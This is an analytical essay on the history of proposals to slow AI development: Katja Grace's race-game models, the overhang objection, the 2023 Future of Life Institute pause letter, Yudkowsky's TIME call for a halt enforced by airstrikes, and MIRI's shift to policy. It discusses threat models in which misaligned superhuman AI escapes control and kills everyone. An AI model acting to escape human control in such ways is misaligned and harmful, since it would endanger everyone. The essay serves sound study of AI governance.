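### Coordination without a treaty

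Grace thought that people imagined coordination as a worldwide agreement that everyone would constantly be tempted to break. She did not think such agreements were hopeless, and cited the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. But she argued that large numbers of people also come to make the same choice in simpler ways. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. People who like Victorian clothes don't wear them in the street, because it isn't done. Norms about acceptable speech can survive even when few people believe in the reasons for them, because people who don't condemn an offender may be condemned themselves.

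Grace argued that if AI is likely to kill everyone, including its makers, people should avoid building it out of self-interest, just as they avoid eating sand. This would mostly require spreading accurate information. Even if fewer people were convinced, general disapproval might discourage researchers, and many countries might separately adopt similar rules because they would have similar reasons to fear losing power to machines.

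A reader pointed out a weakness in the comparison. A company decides whether to build something 1% better than the current best system, rather than choosing between an AI that kills everyone and nothing at all. Each step usually brings a more useful product and no disaster, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. If 99 companies think the next step is too dangerous and one does not, that company can still take it. Information might well stop people from knowingly building a lethal AI, but it is much harder to see how it would stop them from disagreeing about where the danger starts.

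Grace also argued that slowing AI might be more mundane than people assumed. She suspected that many pictured terrorism or a utopian global agreement. Her suggestions included persuading researchers and funders to stop advancing AI, restricting the supply of chips, and getting laboratories to publish less. For example, journals could certify a discovery without releasing the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues had arranged something like this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

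Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, replied that these measures were too varied to count as a single proposal, and that many were already happening. He preferred to define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone releases the resulting systems. He agreed that there was little work on slowing AI in this sense, but thought Grace had mostly answered misconceptions about AI policy in general. When somebody objected that restricting releases would reduce funding and therefore slow progress, he answered that sales of the most powerful systems had not, so far, been the main reason computation was getting cheaper. The dispute matters because a company can agree to release its systems more carefully without agreeing to build them any later.

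### The race games

To answer the objection about losing a race, Grace compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and the player with more weapons takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Building is better whatever the other player does, though both would be better off if neither built.

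In the "suicide race", a builder again loses one unit for building, but if anybody builds, everyone also loses ten units. No sensible player builds, even if the other is about to. Grace's third game lies between the arms race and the suicide race. Building destroys everything with some probability p, and otherwise the arms race payoffs apply. A lone builder loses 1 for building, loses another 10 with probability p, and gains 10 with probability 1 − p, which averages 9 − 20p.

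| What happens | Expected result for the player | p = 0 (arms race) | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (suicide race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player builds alone | 9 − 20p | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Player holds back, other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 − 10p | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice when 9 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.45. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10p > −10, or p < 0.9. So a player should always build if p is below 0.45 and never build if it is above 0.9. Between those values, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace used p = 0.5 as her example, where both players do well if both hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone.

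In that middle range, a player's best choice depends largely on whether they trust the other not to build. At p = 0.5, a player should build if they see more than a 20% chance that the other will. That threshold rises to 50% at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.75. Two players who would both prefer restraint may therefore build out of fear that the other will, particularly when the risk is only moderately high. Grace suggested that a player facing an opponent who was already racing should also talk to them, rather than just hold back and hope for the best.

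The thresholds depend on numbers that Grace made up, as she pointed out. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, and everything else stayed the same, a lone builder would gain by building only if p were below about 0.08. A player whose rival was certain to build should still build at any risk up to 0.9, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger and avoids being conquered. In reality, a second project might well add to the danger by leaving both sides less time for safety.

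Both players also have to believe the same p. If one thinks the risk is 5% and the other 95%, the optimist builds and the pessimist's restraint saves nobody. The survey figure is a problem for Grace's argument, since anyone who put the risk at 5–10% and accepted her original payoffs would always build. But she claimed only that it was far from obvious that AI was an arms race, and changing the payoff for extinction shows how easily the answer shifts.

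Readers wanted a more realistic game. One suggested that AI begins as an arms race and becomes a suicide race after enough progress, though no one can tell exactly when. In that game, every developer has a reason to go as close to the dangerous point as they dare, and with enough developers, somebody will misjudge it. Another reader preferred a historical example to invented payoffs, and recalled that physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead anyway.

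Others later used similar arguments against racing. *The Hopium Wars* describes the competition to build AGI as a suicide race, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argued that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can steal it and catch up. He thought winning was crucial only if AI improves so suddenly that nobody can catch the leader, and that alignment would be crucial in that case too. He therefore considered it inconsistent to dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology while rejecting any delay on the grounds that the race must be won.

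### Going slowly against a rival who races

Grace reported an argument she often had with friends. They accepted that nobody gains from a race that kills everyone. But if there was a small chance of surviving an unaligned AI, and the other side was going to build one anyway, they argued that it might still be worth racing to make sure the better side won. The other side might be more foolish, or fix its current values in place permanently, and it might not use anyone else's safety research. Because the whole future was at stake, even a small chance of improving it could matter a great deal.

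She built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet to test this. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Effort on capabilities improves its chance of building AGI first, and effort on safety makes AGI more likely to be safe, partly even if the other side builds it. In one of her examples:

- an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future;
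- the rival spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety;
- a player who neglects safety completely has a 50% chance of finishing first, and one who achieves full safety has no chance;
- half of the player's safety work also benefits the rival;
- the rival would misuse an aligned AGI 5% of the time, with a mediocre and slightly bad result, and would turn 5% of mediocre lock-ins into something actively terrible.

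In this case, the player in the model does best by spending everything on safety, although most people would expect racing to be the right choice because the AI is fairly safe and the rival has somewhat worse judgement. The player then has no chance of winning, but the spending gets the rival halfway to full safety, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for either side.

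We can roughly compare the strategies by counting the best future as 1 and doom as 0, assuming that any outcome not listed is the best one, and taking "halfway to full safety" to mean an even chance that the AGI is aligned. The expected value is then about 0.86 if both sides race and about 0.91 if the player works only on safety. Almost all of the gain comes from the rival using the safety research. If the rival used none of it, racing and caution would have about the same expected value, and if the rival also had much worse values, racing would be better. Grace's friends doubted her on these two points. She did not think much of her models either, but she thought they were better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

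Grace's case for slowing AI is stronger if the risk is greater. A well-intentioned company achieves little by finishing first if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe, and Grace thought this might well be true. Technical pessimism therefore weakens one of the main arguments against slowing AI. Shah worried that restrictions would fall mainly on companies that had safety teams and admitted to building AGI, while others escaped them by claiming to make powerful tools. This would be a serious loss if the careful companies had a good chance of getting alignment right, but which company is ahead matters much less to someone who thinks none of them knows how.

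### Friends, strangers and other countries

Grace rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray AI researchers. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as enemies, morons or Luddites. She replied that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, that many already think their work might, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She accepted that they might still punish people who asked them to slow down, but wrote that the honest objection would then be that "we might get punished".

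Grace argued that even if the AI safety community did have to protect its friendships, other people could campaign instead. She thought that discussions of strategy were too often about what "we" should do, meaning either the AI safety community or the United States. Her example was an American government that would gladly restrict AI but does not dare to for fear that China would race ahead. China could then propose that both countries slow down, and the Americans would agree, so somebody could explain this to people in China.

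Grace had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist without much difficulty, and guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who lived close to the AI safety community. She also thought it might not be necessary to convince the public. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow AI down a good deal, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

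Grace's conversations are a poor sample, and some readers had found that their own friends and relatives thought the idea was crazy. The most detailed criticism concerned people with power. The critic argued that policymakers and most AI experts considered the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress, and that mild public unease would not change their minds. President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the conclusion was that there was no immediate threat. The critic also argued that most AI companies spent almost nothing on safety, so they were unlikely to abandon a very profitable product. The critic wanted researchers to focus first on evidence that could persuade sceptics, such as demonstrations of AI systems behaving dangerously. Grace had also listed demonstrations as a way to slow AI, and the two disagreed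 mainly about how much support for caution already existed.

Another worry was that officials would write the wrong rules. Grace did not think this mattered much if the aim was only to slow AI down, because ill-informed regulations routinely slow things down unintentionally. One critic suggested, with little confidence, that a ban on training runs above $10 million might even bring AGI closer, because researchers would look for better algorithms instead of building larger systems. Another saw a conflict with Grace's claim that opposing AGI is not opposing technology, because rules that indiscriminately obstruct anything near AI would also obstruct the medical applications she hoped people would pursue instead.

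### What a few years could be worth

Yudkowsky had dismissed voluntary restraint because it would gain only a year or so. Grace replied that even a couple of years could be valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Each extra year would also add eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time would have to go to something useful. International relations change often, so countries that could not cooperate now might be able to later. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when people realised how serious Covid-19 was, and a year's delay might persuade people to grant more. Finally, she thought it would be better to face doom after a few years of random events than to face it today.

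Grace's argument about public opinion is her most direct reply to Yudkowsky. He treated each delay as a fixed amount, but if people use the first year to win a second, the eventual delay could be much longer than anyone could have won at the start. Grace also doubted that a year or two was the right estimate, since regulation and public distaste have often slowed things for much longer. But she gave no evidence about how often a short delay leads to a longer one, and a short delay could make a longer one harder to win if the public saw a year pass without disaster.

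### The overhang objection

Shah thought that slowing AI would create an overhang, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over later. While developers hold back, chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years and nobody trains a larger system for four years. The same budget will then pay for four times as much computation, and developers could skip the intermediate systems from which researchers would have learned the most.

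Paul Christiano made a similar argument about training AI systems on human judgements of their answers. If researchers had avoided this method, AI would have looked less capable for a while. People would have underestimated it, then reacted more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He thought these effects would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay.

One estimate from the same debate was that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because hardware, training and product development proceed at their own pace. If this also works in reverse, holding AI back by a year now would delay dangerous AI by half a year. Researchers would gain a year with present-day systems but lose half a year with the more advanced systems that follow. This is a bad trade if they would learn more than twice as much from a year with the later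 systems as from a year with present-day ones.

Grace knew of arguments against slowing down now. Faster progress now might be smoother, which would make it harder for one developer to get far ahead and easier for everyone to see what was happening. If developers could delay for only a limited time, it might be best to save that delay until safety researchers had more advanced systems to study. She found these arguments plausible, but also "plausibly wrong", and wrote that she knew of no decisive analysis and would not attempt one.

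Others have replied that an overhang is only a side effect of delay, and that no one should assume it outweighs the main effect without examining a particular proposal. The size of the overhang depends on what is stopped. If governments stop large training runs but chip factories keep working, unused computing power accumulates. If they also restrict chip production, less accumulates, although researchers may still improve their algorithms. The complete stop to hardware and software progress that Yudkowsky had described would leave almost no overhang, but it was also the hardest to achieve.

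## Did the calls of March 2023 for a pause and a shutdown rest on technical pessimism?

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky had publicly asked developers to build nothing stronger. The institute wanted a pause of at least six months, and Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt with no end date. Only Yudkowsky's proposal depended on the belief that researchers would not solve alignment in time, although the institute shared some of his worries.

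### What the open letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Other AI research could continue. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the amount of computation in a training run.

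The laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols were to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, label AI-generated content, set up auditing and liability rules, fund technical safety research, and prepare for economic and political disruption.

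The organisers' main complaint was that nobody was planning for advanced AI. They wrote that laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. They thought unelected technology leaders had no right to make these decisions.

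Only the last two questions have much to do with alignment. The word "aligned" occurs once in the main text, in a list of eight qualities that developers should improve. The remark about control comes closest to technical pessimism, but it is about the systems of 2023, not about whether researchers would learn to control later ones. The plan for the pause reflects some technical optimism, because it relies on experts being able to write protocols that make powerful systems safe.

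The Future of Life Institute followed the letter with a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), on 12 April. Most of the paper is about government. It calls for a pause because AI develops at "breakneck pace" while governments move slowly, so regulators need time to catch up. One recommendation is to make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a risk assessment. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

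One of the paper's seven recommendations concerned technical safety research, which the institute argued was falling behind. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, but only about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on making AI safe and aligned, a figure the institute described as probably a lower bound. It wanted much more public money for this work, including at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory. The institute's complaint was that the work was neglected, and it assumed that more money and people would help. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had said in 2021 that more money would mostly produce more low-quality work.

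Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, blamed competition when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in April. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), he attributed the speed of AI development to "Moloch", a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem for the pressures that push people towards outcomes none of them chose. The institute also believed that the leading companies wanted a pause but were afraid of losing ground to one another. A joint commitment would remove that fear. The organisers were therefore much less pessimistic about coordination than Yudkowsky had been in 2022. They had to be, because asking competing companies for a pause makes little sense if none of them wants one.

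The letter was less clear about when the pause should end. Its central sentence was that developers should not build powerful AI until there is good reason to expect that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. Taken literally, this calls for a halt with no fixed end date. The policy paper likewise described a pause lasting until laboratories had adequate safety protocols. People who expected such protocols to take a few months could sign alongside people who expected them to take decades, though the two groups would be supporting very different policies. In 2025 the institute openly asked for a ban on superintelligence until stated conditions were met.

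### Who signed, and why

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had advised on the text. Most other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Pranksters added some false names before the institute improved its checks. By September the institute counted more than 30,000 signatures.

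Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and interviewed 21 people, including computer scientists, a law professor and company executives. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May. The study was written for a course and was not peer-reviewed.

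Almost none of the signatories who discussed their reasons had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed despite thinking that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. These signatories wanted AI development to slow down in some way and thought a letter with famous names would get attention. Some hoped it would give cautious companies an excuse to go slower, while others wanted to reach regulators or the public.

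A few signatories shared the institute's concern about human extinction. Many cared more about harms that had already begun or seemed imminent, such as misinformation, fraud, job losses and the growing power of a few companies. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming but wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger".

Struckman and Kupiec traced nearly all these worries to the fact that nobody understands how large AI systems reach their outputs. That is part of the alignment problem, but the signatories mostly described it as a failure of ordinary engineering. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, asked readers to imagine a railway company with the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, pointed out that civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. On this view, the AI industry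 should be as careful as other industries already are. Yudkowsky also compared AI with a bridge that spring, but he thought that even an industry with proper standards would not yet know how to build a safe superintelligence.

One interviewee, the software researcher James Koppel, wanted a halt for a different reason. He thought nobody should develop AI more powerful than GPT-4 if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. A person can hold this view and expect researchers to solve alignment, because a 99% chance of success would not be enough.

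The study cannot show how common these opinions were among the signatories, because only about a quarter of the people contacted took part and those from MIT were overrepresented. Most answered after several weeks had passed without any company pausing, so they may have remembered expecting less than they did. The study does show that some people signed without believing that alignment was hopeless, or even that a pause was the right policy.

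### What Yudkowsky asked for instead

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) came out on 29 March, when the letter was becoming widely known. Yudkowsky said that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed, but he had declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

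Yudkowsky thought the letter was wrong to focus on AI that competes with humans, because the real danger would begin when AI became smarter than they are. Developers cannot calculate in advance when that will happen, and a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions. Surviving would take preparation, new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from the huge arrays of numbers that developers were training. OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve alignment, and DeepMind, he said, had no plan at all.

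A six-month pause would do little about this. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. The comparison is loose, but even if his estimate was ten times too long, the work would take about three years. He also repeated that researchers cannot learn from a mistake that kills them.

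His proposal was for governments to:

- stop all large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- shut down the large clusters of GPUs on which companies train their most powerful systems, and track every GPU sold;
- limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training algorithms improve;
- make immediate international agreements so that the work does not move elsewhere;
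- be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement builds one.

The falling limit addresses a problem Yudkowsky had raised in *AGI ruin*, where he argued that better algorithms would let ever smaller groups build a lethal system. If algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a limit meant to keep ability constant would also have to halve every year, and after ten years it would be about a thousandth of its original level. Authorities that began by watching a few giant data centres would eventually have to watch fairly ordinary ones. Such a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, unless governments also slow research on algorithms.

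The two proposals rested on quite different beliefs:

| | Open letter | TIME article |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Companies are racing without planning or oversight | Nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe |
| Likely result of carrying on | Social and political harm, perhaps loss of control | Everyone dies |
| Time needed | At least six months | Perhaps 30 years or more |
| Who should act | Companies first, governments if companies fail | Governments, with force if necessary |
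| Prospects of cooperation | Good enough to be worth asking competitors to stop together | Very poor, but not zero |

If researchers had solved alignment a month later, Yudkowsky would have lost most of his case for a halt, and the institute would have lost part of its case. But an aligned AI does what its makers intend, and they may intend to produce propaganda or replace their employees, so the institute could still have asked for time to write rules about that.

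### What had changed since 2022

Yudkowsky was still pessimistic about alignment. In February 2023 he told the hosts of Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, that he expected AI to kill everyone and had no plan he thought likely to work. About five weeks later he published a detailed list of demands for governments.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to accept his proposals. In a note of 31 March in the LessWrong version of the article, he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this "last resort" was really available. He still expected everyone to die. He therefore remained pessimistic about coordination too, though he now allowed that a group of nuclear powers could choose to do something extraordinary if many people one day decided that they did not want to die.

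One reason Yudkowsky gave in the article was that he had begun to hear a different reaction from the public. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first learned about the risk of extinction, they often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found it saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to people in the industry. In 2022 he had judged the chances of restraint mostly by how laboratories were likely to behave. If voters and politicians were easier to convince than AI researchers, the laboratories' likely behavior was a poor basis for that judgment.

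The evidence for this was slight. Yudkowsky had heard it second-hand, and agreeing that nobody should build AGI is much easier than supporting the policies needed to prevent it. One reader sent the article to four friends outside the AI safety community. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but was willing to defer to experts and slow development drastically. Another wanted safeguards but thought the article was overwrought.

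Yudkowsky also had a new answer to his own 2022 argument that if the leading laboratories stopped, somebody else would build the lethal system. A treaty that countries may refuse to sign has the same weakness, and in his note of 31 March he agreed that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. A coalition prepared to destroy data centres in other countries would not need everyone's agreement. The threat of airstrikes attracted most of the criticism, but without it, or equally strong enforcement, his plan would have failed by his own reasoning.

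Some readers saw the TIME article as a reversal. In the comments under "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky had challenged advocates of AI policy to win a ban on gain-of-function research first. When a reader later quoted this alongside the article, he replied that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would solve the problem and therefore saw no doom. He wrote that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "There is just nothing else left."

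A person can reach this position without becoming more optimistic about politics. In the earlier example of winning ten more years, political effort does more good than alignment research if its chance of success is above 1 in 200. If research achieved only a hundredth of what the example assumes, the threshold would fall to 1 in 20,000.

However, Yudkowsky had already rated the chances of alignment at close to zero in April 2022, and he did not campaign for a halt then. His technical pessimism explains why he wanted such a drastic measure. He asked for it in March 2023 partly because the new AI systems had drawn public interest, and partly because he thought a few powerful countries could act without the rest.

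### Was the pause too weak, or aimed at the wrong danger?

Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write about inflated claims for AI, called it misleading and said it focused on "sci-fi" dangers while ignoring the real risks. The institute replied that AI systems were becoming more capable whether or not anyone called them AGI, and that nobody knew where this would stop. It said it was also concerned about present harms, and listed laws and agreements it had supported to reduce them.

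This answers the charge of indifference better than it answers the complaint about the pause itself. A pause in training larger models does nothing about discrimination or misinformation from models already in use. The letter also proposed measures that would help, such as liability and auditing, but governments could adopt those without a pause. A six-month pause makes most sense if the next generation of systems would be considerably more dangerous than GPT-4, which the critics doubted.

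Others worried that a pause would let rival countries catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building an uncontrollable system. It admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would build the political will to put them in place, much as Grace had hoped that one delay might help to win another.

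The organisers cited human cloning, the genetic modification of babies, and gain-of-function research as evidence that societies can pause a technology. Gain-of-function research is an odd choice, since in 2022 sceptics had used the American moratorium on it to show how hard such bans are. The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which Grace had also cited, fits the proposal better, because it led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for continuing safely. But those scientists could mostly name the hazards that worried them, whereas the institute was asking for protocols to cover systems whose abilities nobody could predict.

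Yudkowsky objected that none of this went far enough. One reader asked whether a modest step that governments would accept might be better than an ideal one they would refuse, especially if the modest step made the ideal one less frightening. Yudkowsky had called the pause an improvement, but he was more concerned that people who had just understood the danger would be told that six months could fix it.

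### The argument about airstrikes

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted countries to threaten nuclear attacks on anyone who continued the research. He denied this in his note of 31 March, writing that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that countries should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

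The article supports Yudkowsky on this point, since it mentions airstrikes and "some risk of nuclear exchange" but no nuclear attack by the coalition. The headline was still partly fair, because he had also written that governments should treat preventing extinction from AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear war.

Critics also accused him of calling for violence. He replied in a note of 30 March that every law relies on force, and that writers should be honest about this when they propose one. An effective treaty, he said, might mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He insisted that force under a law or treaty is different from a private attack, and warned that equating the two might encourage terrorism. One reader answered that a person shot by the police is no less dead because the shooting was legal. The reader therefore refused to support the treaty, but agreed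 that anyone who wanted it to work had to accept enforcement.

Another objection was that the plan could make sense only to someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. A critic who put the chance of doom below 20% thought risking nuclear war with China over AI was insane. Another reader thought the proposals could still be reasonable at 10–20%. If enforcement would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and a nuclear war would be as bad as extinction, enforcement is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than half the risk from AI. That limit is 49.5 percentage points if the risk is 99%, 10 points if it is 20%, and 1 point if it is 2%.

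So a 20% risk doesn't by itself make the plan absurd. The critic also assumed that strikes on Chinese data centres would very probably start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky hoped that such strikes would rarely be necessary, because the coalition would announce its intentions well in advance and other countries would believe it. He blamed unclear commitments for both world wars. His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The plan looks safest if China is in the coalition, as in one of his examples, and most dangerous if China is the target.

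Some objections concerned Yudkowsky's evidence and his authority. One reader noted that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3, which seems to conflict with the claim that alignment was falling far behind. Another replied that a system may behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, so the disagreement was again about whether the behavior of weak systems is evidence of how strong ones will behave. Others thought that a person whose estimate of the risk was far higher than most experts' should be careful about urging extreme measures, though the danger is limited because governments would also hear from the other experts. Another risk was that if several years passed without a disaster, the public might take the next warning less seriously.

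### What happened afterwards

The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed the moratorium that the organisers had proposed as a fallback. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified. A signatory interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec suspected that companies had become a little more cautious, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have moved without the letter.

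The letter did better as publicity. UNESCO used it to press member states to act faster on AI ethics. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* to have started the global conversation about AI risk. It had an interest in saying so, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a subject of public debate. But the letter did get the attention that many of its signatories had wanted more than a pause.

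Yudkowsky's article also reached people who had never read LessWrong, and it came up at a White House press briefing. No government adopted his proposal either. But the public reaction that spring gave MIRI a reason to reconsider what it should be doing.

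## Why did MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research?

MIRI changed its priorities during 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. For most of the previous ten years it had studied how to make superhuman AI safe, and mostly talked to people who might help with the technical work. Now it wanted the major governments to agree to stop anyone from building one. MIRI said it changed because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in communication.

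MIRI also changed its leadership. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, began a trial as head of the organisation in February 2023 and officially took over in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. When MIRI announced the changes in October, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He added that wider awareness of AI had since opened up political possibilities, which he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue. The trial began before GPT-4 and the TIME article appeared, so neither can have prompted it. MIRI also said the new titles partly reflected the work people were already doing.

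### Why losing hope in research was not enough

MIRI lost hope in its own research well before it turned to policy. It started to scale back its alignment work in late 2020 and 2021, after its 2017 research push failed, but began moving to communications and governance only in 2023. In between, it looked for better plans, kept some smaller projects going, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. MIRI put its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, with the lowest figure in 2022.

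During those years, MIRI still had much more hope in a pivotal act by an aligned AGI than in a political solution. It had seen little progress towards such an AGI, but negotiating and enforcing a worldwide agreement seemed even harder.

Two modest changes of belief can reverse such a ranking, as a variation on the earlier example of winning ten more years shows. Suppose a certain amount of effort adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if it goes into research. In politics, the same effort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a delay worth 20 points, so it adds 0.02 points on average. If the estimated value of research halves, research is still ahead, by 0.05 to 0.02. If the estimated chance of political success triples instead, research is ahead by 0.1 to 0.06. If both estimates change, politics is ahead by 0.06 to 0.05.

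MIRI compared its options in this way, though it published no figures like these. It wrote that its policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Although MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment, it thought humanity's overall situation looked slightly less bleak than a year earlier.

Technical pessimism was still essential to the argument. When MIRI posted its announcement on LessWrong, one reader worried that it relied too heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. An employee replied that without this premise they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention. If developers could control AI well enough to use it for a task such as building nanotechnology, the employee would rather use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. They would not reduce that plan's chance of working to make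 the United States and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters. For this employee, at least, a halt was a substitute for the pivotal act because nobody knew how to align the AI that would perform it.

### How strong was the evidence?

The main new evidence for technical pessimism was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. These people now found it more plausible that someone could build a lethal AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how long AGI would take. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years.

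This is evidence about how soon AGI will arrive, but only weak evidence about how hard it is to align. MIRI still thought most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties, but it did not cite a promising line of research that had recently failed. Someone who thought alignment needed five more years of work could have accepted the poll and remained hopeful.

MIRI cited several developments in support of its greater hope in communication:

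- The public had reacted better than expected to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and his TIME article, which was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week.
- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had made public statements about the danger.
- The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- The US Senate had invited Bourgon to a forum on AI risk, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

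Before 2023, few people at MIRI would have expected a Senate leader to use the term p(doom), and Bourgon found the senators' interest heartening. But Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications staff, later reported that Bourgon was one of only sixteen guests, and the forum's title already included the words "doomsday scenarios". The forum took place in December, so it could only confirm a strategy that MIRI had already adopted.

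The other evidence has similar limits. Page views include readers who thought the TIME article was absurd. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate the danger, told MIRI that it had measured the article's effectiveness and that the numbers were "actually pretty good", but persuading readers doesn't by itself change laws. The extinction statement called for the risk to be a global priority but did not ask anyone to stop building AI, so company heads could sign it and continue as before. Nearly all the evidence came from the United States, while the agreement MIRI wanted would need several major powers.

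All this made it likely that officials would listen to MIRI, but gave little reason to expect them to sign a treaty. MIRI did not claim much more than that. It wrote that public opinion would have to shift further, and that even if policymakers were unreceptive now, its work could prepare for a time when they were more alarmed, perhaps after a serious AI accident. Because MIRI had little hope for research, it needed less political evidence to justify the change than people who thought alignment had a fair chance of success.

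### A halt, an off switch and smarter humans

MIRI set itself three objectives, and expected the first two to take priority over the third:

- In policy, it would try to make an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI more likely. The halt would last until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users.
- In communications, it would explain its views to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
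- In research, it would continue some alignment work and add studies that could help with policy.

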